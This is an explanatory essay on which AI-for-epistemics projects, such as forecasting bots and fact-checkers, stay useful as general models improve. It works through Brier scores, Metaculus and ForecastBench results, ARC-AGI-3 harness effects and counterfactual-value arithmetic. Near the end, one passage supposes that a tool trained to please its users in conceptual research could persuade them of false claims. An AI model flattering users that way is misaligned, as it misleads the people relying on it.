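# Choosing epistemic AI projects that better general models will not make redundant

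## How a better general model can erase an epistemic tool

An epistemic AI tool is an AI system or service that helps people reach accurate beliefs and well-founded decisions. For example, a forecasting bot takes a question, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates before July, and returns a probability. An automated fact-checker searches for sources on a claim, traces them back to the sources they rely on, and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. A policy-analysis assistant for officials and their staff might explain an unfamiliar subject to a minister's office in a few minutes, or set out the likely effects of two versions of a law.

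Teams that make such tools usually start from a general model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They build a scaffold around it, consisting of the prompts, search steps and software that make the model better at one task. The scaffold of a forecasting bot might have the model estimate how often similar events have happened (the base rate), adjust that estimate after reading recent news, and average several attempts. Some teams also fine-tune the model, which means they train it further on examples of the task.

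Building a tool this way is cheap, and the tool can improve whenever the model under it improves. But everyone else gets the new model too. If the new model forecasts as well from a one-line prompt as last year's model did inside the scaffold, and the scaffold adds nothing to it, users have no reason to keep paying for the tool or to open it.

### Scoring a forecast

Forecasting is the easiest place to see whether a tool still adds anything, because events show which forecasts were right. The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a bot gives three events probabilities of 80%, 30% and 60%, and only the first happens. The squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, and their mean is about 0.16. A perfect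 forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. The bot did better than 0.25, but most of its penalty came from the third question, where it leaned the wrong way.

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 30 of 100 events happen and a bot assigns 30% to each, its calibration is perfect and its Brier score is 0.21, but its forecasts do not distinguish the events that happen from those that don't. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, a philanthropic funder's call for projects on AI forecasting and reasoning, therefore uses "accuracy" to mean performance on a "proper" scoring rule, which rewards both calibration and informativeness (giving high probabilities to the events that do occur).

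The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for reporting their honest estimates. If an event has a true chance p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so an honest estimate gives the forecaster its best expected score. The forecaster can't change the first term, so even an ideal forecaster scores well above zero on questions that are hard to call. This limits how far a specialist tool can get ahead of a good general model.

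### Three routes to redundancy

In *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024), Lukas Finnveden wrote that improving AI's epistemic abilities in the short run looked straightforward. But he expected much of that work to stop mattering after a couple of years, because of what AI researchers call the bitter lesson and because people with more resources would do the same work better.

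*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews seventy years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation end up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, but its price falls exponentially, so they have vastly more of it in slightly longer than a typical research project takes. In chess, many researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same course about twenty years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used more computation and less human knowledge beat systems with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Built-in knowledge can mislead researchers because it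 helps at first, and pleases them, before progress levels off.

Sutton was writing about research methods, not products, but his description closely fits a scaffold. An instruction to look up the base rate first is a human forecasting technique written into software. Finnveden expected later forecasting systems to drop such fixed sequences and move freely between kinds of evidence, using base rates when they help, much as a human forecaster does. For questions about the next day's news, he expected them to rely on habits too subtle to write down, learned by training on very large sets of questions that other models had generated and resolved. If that happens, a year spent perfecting a fixed sequence will have produced little of lasting value.

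The second route requires only that a company have a reason to do the work, not an advance in method. Finnveden wrote that large companies already had huge incentives to develop ways to train models on synthetic data (text that models produce themselves), agents that can work on a task for longer, and agents that can use software made for humans. All of these make a general model better at research and forecasting as a by-product. Coefficient Giving expected AI companies, by default, to add search and reasoning features, reduce how often models invent facts, and make research assistants that no longer cite papers or court cases that do not exist. A small team whose selling point is a research assistant with real references is therefore competing with something that the company that supplies its model intends to ship anyway. Coefficient Giving expected subtler errors and biases to remain,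 since these do not hurt sales.

Finnveden's two routes call for different precautions, and a project can be exposed to one but not the other. Training on synthetic data clearly uses computation in place of human knowledge, so Sutton's argument does not count against it. Finnveden still advised against working on it to improve forecasting, because researchers at AI companies would explore it on their own. A hand-written procedure for checking claims about small towns' budgets has the opposite problem. No large company is likely to want that market, but a model that can read a budget without instructions will be able to check the claims without the procedure.

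A tool can also fail because its technical basis changes. In *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) warned that work on an application may stop working with new systems or become unnecessary, as happened when deep learning made earlier generations of translation software obsolete. The vulnerable parts of an epistemic tool are those built for a single model, such as prompts that compensate for its quirks or a fine-tuned copy of it. When a different kind of model replaces it, the team has to redo this work, even if the task is as hard as before and no competitor has appeared. Finnveden similarly worried that tools for staff inside AI companies might need a great deal of what he called "schlep-work" that would not carry over to later models.

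The translation example would also illustrate Sutton's point, and in practice the three routes overlap. They are still worth distinguishing because a tool's maker can respond to each one differently. Using a method that gains from extra computation guards against the first, and choosing work that companies have little reason to do guards against the second. The best protection against the third is to put effort into things that do not depend on any one model.

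### How the advice developed

Enthusiasm for building epistemic tools came slightly before the warning that better general models could make them redundant. In January 2024, Finnveden listed possible projects in Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024). He argued for starting soon partly because trust takes a long time to build, so people who want an institution to be trusted many years from now should start it immediately, and because whoever fills a niche first may keep an advantage permanently.

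In May 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, proposed that entrepreneurs set up organisations to improve forecasting and decision-making with AI. In *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently*, Todd (2024) expected most of these organisations to fine-tune leading models and build scaffolding around them. He wrote that founders would need an approach that would benefit from the next generation of models rather than be made obsolete by it. He did not say how to find one, and described his post as an invitation to explore the area.

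Finnveden's August 2024 essay gave three guidelines for these projects. They should use computation rather than human knowledge, avoid building what others will build better, and inform the people who can influence how AI is used for epistemic purposes. The third guideline relaxes the first two, because a demonstration that persuades a government or an AI company to invest has succeeded even if its tool is out of date a year later. He also thought that people who work on a short-lived project keep the skills they gain.

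Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (March 2025) extended the list of things worth building beyond scaffolds to specialised datasets, ways of grading performance on a task, better user interfaces and a trusted brand. It was more favourable to scaffolds than Finnveden was. It argued that even an improvement the next generation of models is certain to overtake could be worthwhile if it arrives at a critical time or speeds up something else, such as the production of good data. This was part of a wider analysis of how much a project can bring forward a tool that would have arrived anyway. In the appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt preferred curating good datasets to scaffolding particular models. They also pointed to work that AI will automate slowly because it needs human input, and to applications that the market rewards poorly.

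Later writing has mostly refined these points. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career guide that Zershaaneh Qureshi published in September 2025, tells readers to look for gaps in the market. It argues that companies will probably build forecasting tools for financial trading without encouragement, but that there is much less commercial pressure to predict other things. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens once AI systems do much of the development work themselves. It argues that model quality was the main limit on epistemic tools two years before the article appeared, and that human effort in building them has since become a bigger limit. As AI takes over that work, the article argues, the scarce things will be computing power, users' trust, and ways to check whether a tool's answers are right. This makes the second route more pressing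 for anyone choosing a project, since a rival who needed a team of engineers in 2024 may soon need little more than money.

These sources agree on a good deal, but they are not independent. Todd and Finnveden both credit the underlying ideas to Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about the effects of advanced AI, and the 80,000 Hours guide draws heavily on Forethought. Their case rests on general reasoning and a few historical parallels, not on a count of how many epistemic tools lasted and how many did not.

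### The four heuristics

Scattered through this literature are four pieces of advice about which projects to choose. Each source proposes some of them and no source sets out all four as a list, so the set is a combination:

1. Serve a small group whose decisions carry high stakes, because a slight improvement in those decisions could be worth a great deal and people in a crisis will turn to a tool they already use.
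2. Do work that requires independence from model developers, because users who rely on a company's own AI for advice, or on its own word about that AI, cannot tell whether its interests have shaped the answer.
3. Build ground-truth data (cases in which the right answer is known) and a public track record, because good data remain useful when the models change and trust takes years to earn.
4. Take on functions that earn little money, because large companies have little reason to build them.

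The first appears in nearly all the sources. In January 2024 Finnveden suggested a product for government officials and civil servants, and in May Todd suggested a free version for political leaders, so they would already be using it when a huge decision about AI regulation came up. By August Finnveden had added frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, because he expected them to have the strongest AI first and wanted their decisions to be well informed.

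The idea of independence also goes back to the January list, where Finnveden's model was the Congressional Budget Office. The United States set it up in the 1970s so that Congress would depend less on budget figures from an office under the president. He thought a non-partisan agency with its own AI could similarly reduce a government's reliance on the companies' AI advisers. The list also proposed that evaluators and auditors check popular AI models for truthfulness, and his August essay described what their published reports might contain, such as the share of a system's statements that are clearly false. Forethought later recommended public evaluation to organisations with good incentives but little money, as cheaper than building the tools themselves. Todd mentioned independence only as something to weigh against income and access to leading models and to decision-makers inside AI companies.

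The advice on track records comes from Finnveden's January argument about reputation. In the January list, he also wrote that creating relevant datasets could be very important. In August he proposed that AI systems write forecasting questions and resolve them in bulk. The Forethought papers of March 2025 recommended specialised datasets more generally, such as collections of known errors for tools that help people avoid big mistakes.

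The fourth heuristic follows from Finnveden's rule against building what others will build better. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt made the heuristic explicit, and 80,000 Hours later did the same. Todd gave contrary advice for the early years, suggesting that a founder might begin with conventional problems in a profitable field such as finance, to gain scale, credibility and resources, and design the tools from the start so that they could also help in an emergency.

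## Measuring how long a specialist tool stays ahead

Whichever of these heuristics a project follows, its maker needs to know how much better the tool is than the general model that users could open instead. Coefficient Giving asked applicants to describe how their approach differed from the current standard and why they expected it to have an advantage. The firmest answer comes from a test, which takes five steps:

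1. Fix a set of tasks with answers that someone can check. A forecasting tool needs questions about events that will soon happen or fail to happen. A fact-checker needs claims on which specialists have already agreed a verdict.
2. Run the newest general model on every task with a simple prompt and ordinary tools, such as web search. Its score is the plain-model baseline.
3. Run the specialist tool on the same tasks at the same time, so that neither side sees later news.
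4. Compute the lead, which is the tool's score minus the baseline, and work out how much of it could be chance.
5. Repeat the test whenever a frontier developer releases a major model.

A positive lead means the tool is better. Lower Brier scores are better, so for them the lead is the plain model's score minus the tool's. If the plain model scores 0.130 and the tool 0.110, the lead is 0.020.

The standard error of the lead estimates how much chance affects it. It is the standard deviation of the gaps between the two scores on each question, divided by the square root of the number of questions. Two standard errors on either side of the lead give a roughly 95% confidence interval. If the gaps on 100 questions have a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval around a lead of 0.020 runs from 0 to 0.040, so the tool could be level with the model or twice as far ahead as it looks.

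### From a lead to a date

How long the lead lasts depends on how fast general models improve and on the pass-through, the share of that improvement that the tool also gains when its maker puts the new model inside it:

lead after t years = initial lead − (1 − pass-through) × baseline's yearly gain × t

Suppose a hypothetical tool leads a baseline by 0.020 in Brier score, and the baseline improves by 0.015 a year. If the tool gains nothing from new models, the lead closes in 0.020 ÷ 0.015 = 1.3 years. With a pass-through of 0.5, meaning the tool gains half as much as the baseline, the lead shrinks by 0.0075 a year and closes in 2.7 years. With a pass-through of 1, the tool improves as fast as the baseline and the lead stays at 0.020.

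The yearly gain in this example is close to a real estimate. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of research by the forecasting platform and others, cites the Forecasting Research Institute's estimate that the best models were improving by 0.016 Brier points a year.

When a new model comes out, a team can measure its tool's pass-through by running the old and new models both with and without the scaffold. Suppose the score without the scaffold improves from 0.130 to 0.115, and the score with it improves from 0.110 to 0.103. The gains are 0.015 and 0.007, so the pass-through is 0.007/0.015, or about 0.47, and the tool's lead has fallen from 0.020 to 0.012.

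The formula assumes that nobody improves the scaffold. Further work by the team adds to the lead, but a tool that stays on an old model can do worse than the formula predicts because the model's knowledge goes out of date. In tests on past events with the Daily Oracle benchmark, which Metaculus cites, models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

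### Custom bots against simple ones

The best evidence on how a specialist tool's lead changes over time comes from forecasting, because Metaculus has run bot tournaments since 2024 and enters its own simple template bots. Each template bot receives the question, some background and a summary of recent news. A short prompt tells it to consider the time left, the status quo and one scenario for each outcome before giving a probability. Metaculus has kept this prompt nearly the same while changing the model behind it, so the template bots are close to a plain-model baseline.

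The tournaments use a logarithmic score that compares forecasters by the probability each gave to what happened. Zero means equal accuracy, and a positive score means a forecaster did better than the others. In most seasons Metaculus also compares a team of the best bots with a team of its Pro forecasters, people with strong records on the platform. The bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts.

| Season | Place of a leading template bot | Bot team's score against the Pros (95% interval) |
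|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 4th | −11.3 (−21.8 to −0.7) |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 6th | −8.9 (−18.8 to 1) |
| First quarter 2025 | 1st | −17.7 (−28.3 to −7.0) |
| Second quarter 2025 | 2nd | −20.0 (−28.6 to −11.4) |
| Fall 2025 | 10th | no comparison |
| Spring 2026 | none in the top 10 | −1.25 (−4.87 to 2.37) |

For the first year, the template bots beat most of their competitors. In early 2025, a template bot running OpenAI's o1 won the tournament, so no custom bot was ahead of the best plain model. Metaculus found that the choice of model mattered more than anything else in those seasons.

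By fall 2025, 34 of the 39 developers who answered Metaculus's survey used a frontier model, and differences between scaffolds began to show. The top five scaffolded bots beat the same model without a scaffold by 5 to 11 points per question. Since models without scaffolds were improving by about 0.9 points a month, Metaculus estimated that good scaffolding was equivalent to about nine months of model progress.

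The formula is easy to apply to a lead expressed in months. A nine-month lead lasts nine months if the pass-through is 0 and eighteen if it is 0.5. In practice, the custom bots seem to have moved further ahead of the template bots. Spring 2026 was the first tournament in which no template bot reached the top ten, and only one made the top twenty. That tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions.

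The ranks exaggerate the change, since a larger field makes a top-ten place harder to get. The twelve best template bots also ran on models from 2025, although the tournament continued until mid-April 2026. Entrants change both their models and scaffolds between seasons, so the results cannot separate a high pass-through from hard work by the bots' makers.

Estimates of the lead have varied since then. In July 2026 *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, noted that the nine-month figure was already about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it understated progress. By November the blog's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models only about six months behind the specialised systems. These are informal judgements, but a gap of six months or more a year after Metaculus' first measurement suggests that teams can stay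 ahead if they swap in new models and keep working.

### Bots against human forecasters

The Pros won every comparison, but the last one was close. A score of −20 on a yes-or-no question means the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −1.25 means about 1% less. The spring 2026 comparison covered 99 questions, and its interval includes zero, so Metaculus found no statistically significant difference between the teams. Nine of the ten individual Pros still outscored every individual bot on these questions.

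The plain models are further behind. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that they would pass the platform's ordinary community of forecasters by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records). Its baseline leaderboard accepts only models with simple prompts, while its tournament leaderboard also allows tools, extra context, fine-tuning and combinations of models. Half of the questions come from data series such as economic statistics and share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better).

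In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems was no longer distinguishable from that of the superforecasters. The best of them came from Cassi AI, a specialist company whose system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent evidence and combines several models. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, both of which train general models, the chance was about 15%. A further 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary board, which covers only questions from data series.

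Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, has disputed the comparison. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) pointed out in April that the preliminary board leaves out market questions, on which superforecasters then led the best AI by 80.3 to 75.8. By July, Cassi's system had passed them on those questions. Another objection, in the company's *Not So Fast*, still stands. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human record. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall of 2026.

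ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters the benchmark had tested by 11 August beat that price, after adjusting for the number of attempts. On questions like these, the right baseline for a specialist tool may be the market price, which anyone can copy for free, rather than a general model.

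### The first AI win in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest in which people and bots compete on the same questions. In the spring 2026 edition, an AI from the startup Preseen came third, while a template bot running Claude 4.5 Sonnet finished 33rd of 1,130. The next edition ended on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it and that other AIs came second and fifth. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places.

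The win is real, but we can infer less about human forecasters from it than the headlines suggest. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the contest lasts four months, so it does not test forecasts over years. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a newsletter post by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compared Cup placings to exhibition results. With a few dozen questions and hundreds of entrants, luck also strongly affects who comes first.

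For anyone choosing a project, the winner's small budget matters more than his win. Jeffrey Liang estimates that he built the bot in under 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. In Metaculus' fall 2025 survey, development time had almost no correlation with score (r = 0.08), although every respondent who reported at least 80 hours of work won prize money. A specialist bot can therefore be well ahead of the plain model without being ahead of what another capable hobbyist could build.

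The contests also leave out much of what decision-makers want to know, such as conditional forecasts, which estimate what will follow if, say, a government adopts a policy. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and was preparing a new test. Forecasts over decades are even harder to check. A tool may have a larger lead on these kinds of questions, or no lead at all, and its maker would have to build a test to find out.

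### When the developer builds the scaffold

Outsiders build most forecasting scaffolds, but for ARC-AGI-3 the developer designed the parts that mattered. This benchmark puts AI systems into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and people can solve all the games. A model plays through software called a harness, which is a kind of scaffold.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, published results for two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. Astra scored 62.7% on it, for about $26,000. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off. Astra scored 99.9% with it, for about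 $19,000. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the adapter, against 35.2% on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already tested these features on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A scaffold can hold a model back as well as help it. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time, and had dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long.

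These results are strong evidence against the idea that better models make scaffolds irrelevant, since the same model gained 37 points. They are much weaker evidence for investing in a specialist tool, because the two features are general settings that any customer can switch on and that OpenAI also uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, similarly rejected harnesses made to solve the benchmark but accepted general settings open to all users.

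By that reasoning, the plain-model baseline should include such settings. If an independent team had written its own memory software for these games and compared it with Astra on the Standard harness, it could have reported a lead of up to 37 points. That lead would have disappeared once the team's customers turned on OpenAI's settings.

Companies other than the model's developer can make these gains too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that its open-source harness raised Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to that score, from 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is the vendor's own figure, and a harness that anyone can download doesn't give anyone a lasting lead either. Model developers have good reason to build in memory management, because it is useful for almost every task. Information that the general model can't reach is harder for them to build in. Hindustan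 Times gives the example of Mantic, a British forecasting startup that supplies its AI with specialist datasets from behind paywalls.

### Errors that distort the lead

An outdated baseline makes the lead look too large. If plain models improve by 0.015 Brier points a year, a comparison with a six-month-old model adds 0.0075 to the tool's apparent lead, more than a third of the 0.020 in the invented example. In early December 2026, Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #197* described GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, which makes it newer than any model in the forecasting contests above. Zvi also thought it had become more intelligent but less useful in many ways. Running several recent models and taking the best score is therefore safer than assuming that the newest one is strongest.

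Unequal test conditions distort a comparison just as an old model does. After Astra's launch, many outlets compared its 99.9% score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the adapter. TNW was one of these outlets and later corrected itself in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Leaked answers can make a specialist tool's measured lead over general models too large or too small. When a team backtests its tool on past events, the tool's search may turn up articles published after the outcome, which inflates the lead. If the newest general model learned the outcomes in training, its score improves and the test understates the lead. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not help. One paper that Metaculus cites found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models only pretended not to know the answers. Metaculus also distrusts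 several claims that AI had matched superforecasters, because they rest on backtests. A team can avoid the problem by testing on questions whose answers do not exist yet. If it trains its model on resolved questions, it has to keep those out of the test.

As general models saturate a benchmark, the lead it can measure for a specialist tool shrinks towards zero. Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, so no specialist system can lead it there by more than 0.1 percentage points, however much better that system might be at harder games. The Forecasting Research Institute says ForecastBench is not saturated, because AI systems may still improve beyond the level of superforecasters. But the room for a lead on it shrinks as general models approach an ideal forecaster's score.

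If a tool's measured lead is smaller than the noise in the measurement, the tool may actually be behind, and small samples make this more likely. In the spring 2026 tournament, two bots had average scores good enough for the top five, but one had answered only 51 questions and the other 137. Metaculus ranks bots by total score partly so that a lucky run on a small number of questions doesn't put a bot at the top of the table.

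When a team tries many versions of its tool and reports the best, noise biases the result in the tool's favour, because the top-scoring version has usually been lucky too. Choosing versions by the wrong measure can also mislead a team. Metaculus used automated methods to improve a prompt for GPT-4.1, and the new prompt beat the original when scored on agreement with the platform's community forecast. But in the live fall 2025 tournament, over about 350 questions, the new prompt averaged 2.76 points and the original 4.71.

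## Estimating what a project adds if others would build it later

What a project adds depends on what its users would have had without it, rather than on its tool's lead over today's general models. Suppose an independent fact-checker opens in March, and the following January a large company releases one that is just as good and takes all its users. The project let people check claims for ten months that they otherwise could not have checked. If two teams build the same forecasting service, and one launches a week before the other and keeps the customers for ten years, its project added only one week, because those customers would otherwise have had the same forecasts a week later.

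The counterfactual window is the time during which users have a function only because the project exists. It runs from the project's delivery until an equivalent would have arrived anyway. It was ten months for the fact-checker and one week for the forecasting service.

The equivalent may be a general model, a rival's tool or something that users put together themselves. The lead and the pass-through can be used to estimate roughly when a general model will catch up, but not when a rival will. Jeffrey Liang's low-budget win in the Metaculus Cup suggests that a forecasting startup could be well ahead of every general model and still have only a few weeks before a rival matches it.

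### What shortens the window

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe several "futility dynamics" that reduce how much a project can speed up an application. One is that companies fill many of the best openings early, leaving little to speed up. Another is that the project's funding displaces other investment. If a charity pays for a research assistant, investors who would have backed a similar one may put their money elsewhere, and the field returns to where it would have been unless the charity keeps paying.

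Automation can also make the work easy to repeat. In a podcast about the 2025 article, Vaintrob's interviewer compared this to designing special computers for scientific research in the early days of personal computing, when the same computing power would have been very cheap five years later. Finally, the technical foundations can shift, as they did for translation software. The other dynamics end a project's window early, but a shift in foundations can leave it with no window at all if the tool no longer works or nobody needs it by the time it is ready.

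How far a project can bring an application forward is a matter of judgement. Forethought found it hard to imagine speeding up an important application by decades. It estimated a few weeks or months for the most obviously profitable applications, and many months or even years for some that are harder to envision or that the market rewards less. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that the market may take a year or two to compensate.

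80,000 Hours supports the idea of a lag between a technology and its products with the example of COVID-19 vaccines, which arrived in late 2020 although scientists had proven the underlying mRNA technology in the mid-2000s. The comparison is loose, since vaccines need clinical trials and most epistemic tools do not. Vaintrob estimates that AI capabilities often exist at least some months before anyone turns them into usable products.

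These effects are weaker for work that is poorly rewarded and slow to be automated, such as experiments limited by the speed of biological processes. The appendices favour this kind of work. They also recommend aiming for benefits that arrive soon, because the near future is easier to predict and the foundations have less time to change.

A project can also use a demonstration to persuade others to invest, but Finnveden was only moderately confident in this approach. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he wondered whether a demonstration in one field would change people's minds, or whether they would go by their general impression of how clever the models are.

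### When a short window is enough

Forethought gave two reasons for building short-lived scaffolds, and Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt apply them to tools in general. The first is that a tool may arrive at a crucial time. Vaintrob's example is a boost that lasts only from one generation of GPT models to the next, which may still be worth the effort if governments face a serious problem in that period. She also argues that a month's head start means more when AI is improving quickly, because a month then covers a larger gap in capability.

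The order in which capabilities arrive can also matter. A tool for verifying agreements about a dangerous system is most useful to governments before that system exists, so a delay of a few weeks could remove most of the tool's value.

The second reason is persistence: an early gain can lead to later ones. A forecasting tool that works a year early can start collecting data a year early, which may bring its successor sooner too. A project can also attract investment or leave behind knowledge that helps the team that overtakes it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not expect such gains to continue forever, and the market's compensation weakens them. A team that relies on persistence to justify its project should therefore be able to say what the project will pass on and who will use it.

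### A worked example

Imagine a team that is building a policy-analysis assistant for city governments and will deliver it at month 6. Without the team, there is a 60% chance that an equivalent arrives at month 18 and a 40% chance that it arrives at month 9. The window is therefore either 12 months or 3 months:

expected window = 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 3 = 8.4 months

The project's value is the length of the window in months, times the number of decisions per month, times the average benefit per decision. If the window is 8.4 months and the assistant informs 50 decisions a month, improving each by $2,000 on average, the project adds 8.4 × 50 × $2,000 = $840,000.

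The table changes one input at a time. Delivery slips to month 12 in the short-window case, and the slower equivalent takes until month 24 in the long-window case.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Value at low | Value at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected window (months) | 3.6 | 8.4 | 12 | $360,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Decisions per month | 10 | 50 | 100 | $168,000 | $1,680,000 |
| Benefit per decision | $200 | $2,000 | $20,000 | $84,000 | $8,400,000 |

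Because the formula multiplies the inputs, a 10% error in any of them changes the answer by 10%. The benefit per decision adds the most uncertainty because the team knows least about it. A team can guess arrival dates to within several months and can count its users, but it does not see what officials would have decided without the assistant. A small trial in which some officials use the assistant and others do not would therefore improve the estimate more than further research on competitors.

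Of the three inputs, the team has the most control over the window, through its delivery date. Each month of delay up to month 9 shortens the expected window by one month, so a three-month delay cuts it from 8.4 months to 5.4. After month 9, each month of delay shortens it by 0.6 months, because there is a 40% chance that officials already have an equivalent.

When a single decision matters most, the project's contribution depends on the date of that decision rather than the length of the window. It equals the benefit of improving the decision times the chance that no equivalent exists by then. The project gets full credit for a budget vote at month 8, 60% for a vote at month 12, and none for a vote at month 20. It also gets none if the tool isn't ready in time for the vote, however long its window is.

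The example assumes that the benefit stays constant until the window closes. If general models catch up gradually and the benefit falls in a straight line to zero, the project adds half as much, or $420,000.

The same arithmetic can show when to wait. Forethought advises leaving some work until AI can do it cheaply, to free people for other things. Suppose building now costs $400,000, while waiting lets the team deliver at month 13 for $40,000. Waiting shortens the expected window to 0.6 × 5 = 3 months. At $100,000 of benefit a month, building now nets $440,000 and waiting nets $260,000. With 20 decisions a month instead of 50, the benefit falls to $40,000 a month, so building now loses $64,000 and waiting nets $80,000. The two plans net the same amount when the benefit is about $67,000 a month. If cheaper development also lets the slower rival deliver at month 13, waiting adds nothing.

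### As AI does more of the building

The case for waiting depends on AI taking over development. In April 2026, Forethought expected this shift to leave compute, trust and ground truth as the scarce inputs. A team with a large computing budget could then spend it on AI systems that do the product design and engineering, on the experiments those systems run, and perhaps on training specialised models.

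Adoption and trust are harder to buy, since people rely on what they already use and trust. Ground truth is also scarce. Coding agents improved quickly partly because developers can check whether a program works. Most epistemic tools can become fairly useful by relying on the general model's judgement, but making them excellent requires some way to tell good answers from bad ones. Where only people can do that, their judgement becomes a larger share of the cost as everything else gets cheaper.

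If the argument holds, windows will generally be shorter. In the example, if automation brings the slower equivalent forward from month 18 to month 12, the expected window falls from 8.4 months to 4.8. The argument affects the four heuristics differently.

Serving small groups with high-stakes decisions is still a fairly good heuristic when others would build the same tool later, because getting an organisation to adopt a tool takes meetings, approvals and practice, which cheaper software does little to speed up. Forethought recommends putting early versions into use where adoption is the main obstacle, even if they are not yet very good. The heuristic is weaker when the users have plenty of compute. A frontier developer's leadership, for example, could soon have its own AI build whatever an outside team offers.

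If the companies with the most compute also build the strongest tools, users have more reason to want a check from someone with different incentives. But a small independent organisation may not be able to match those tools, so Forethought encourages such organisations to work on public evaluation and favours tools that outsiders can audit.

Ground-truth data gains the most from an early start, though only some kinds do. If AI systems can write and resolve forecasting questions in bulk, anyone with compute can build a similar dataset. Forethought advises collecting data now that takes human time to produce, such as experts' judgements about wise decisions or recordings of how researchers discuss a problem. A track record is also hard to copy, since nobody can make dated forecasts about events that have already happened.

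Falling software costs weaken the case for low-revenue tools the most. Companies won't build a tool that costs $500,000 and will earn $100,000, but it becomes profitable once AI cuts the cost to $50,000. Low revenue will still keep rivals away where the cost comes from something other than software, such as reviewers' time or years of maintenance.

The effect also varies by type of tool. Forethought expects forecasting to attract investment without much help, because forecasts can be checked against events and good tools can build a track record. This suggests that a project building a general forecasting service would be ahead of others only briefly. For tools that track misinformation, responsible builders currently have an advantage in editorial judgement and expertise. That advantage will shrink as compute matters more, so they have a reason to start early.

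In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people are bad at telling whether an argument clarifies a question or merely satisfies them. A tool trained to please its users could therefore persuade them of false claims, and its benefit per decision could be negative. A longer window before others build a similar tool would then increase the harm.

### Whether the market will build these tools anyway

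A commenter on Forethought's 2025 article argued that epistemic tools will mostly appear by default, because politicians, business leaders and academics would all like better predictions of which policies will be popular or which papers will replicate. The commenter would rather focus on automating research into AI safety and governance, which companies have less reason to fund. 80,000 Hours accepts the general point that commercial incentives reduce what a project adds.

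The reply in that discussion was that the case for a project depends on when the tools arrive, and the objection is only that they will arrive eventually. The objection would also count against automating safety research, which is in the interest of whichever company is ahead. 80,000 Hours adds that if people wait, good decision-making tools may arrive only after AI matches human abilities, which could be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

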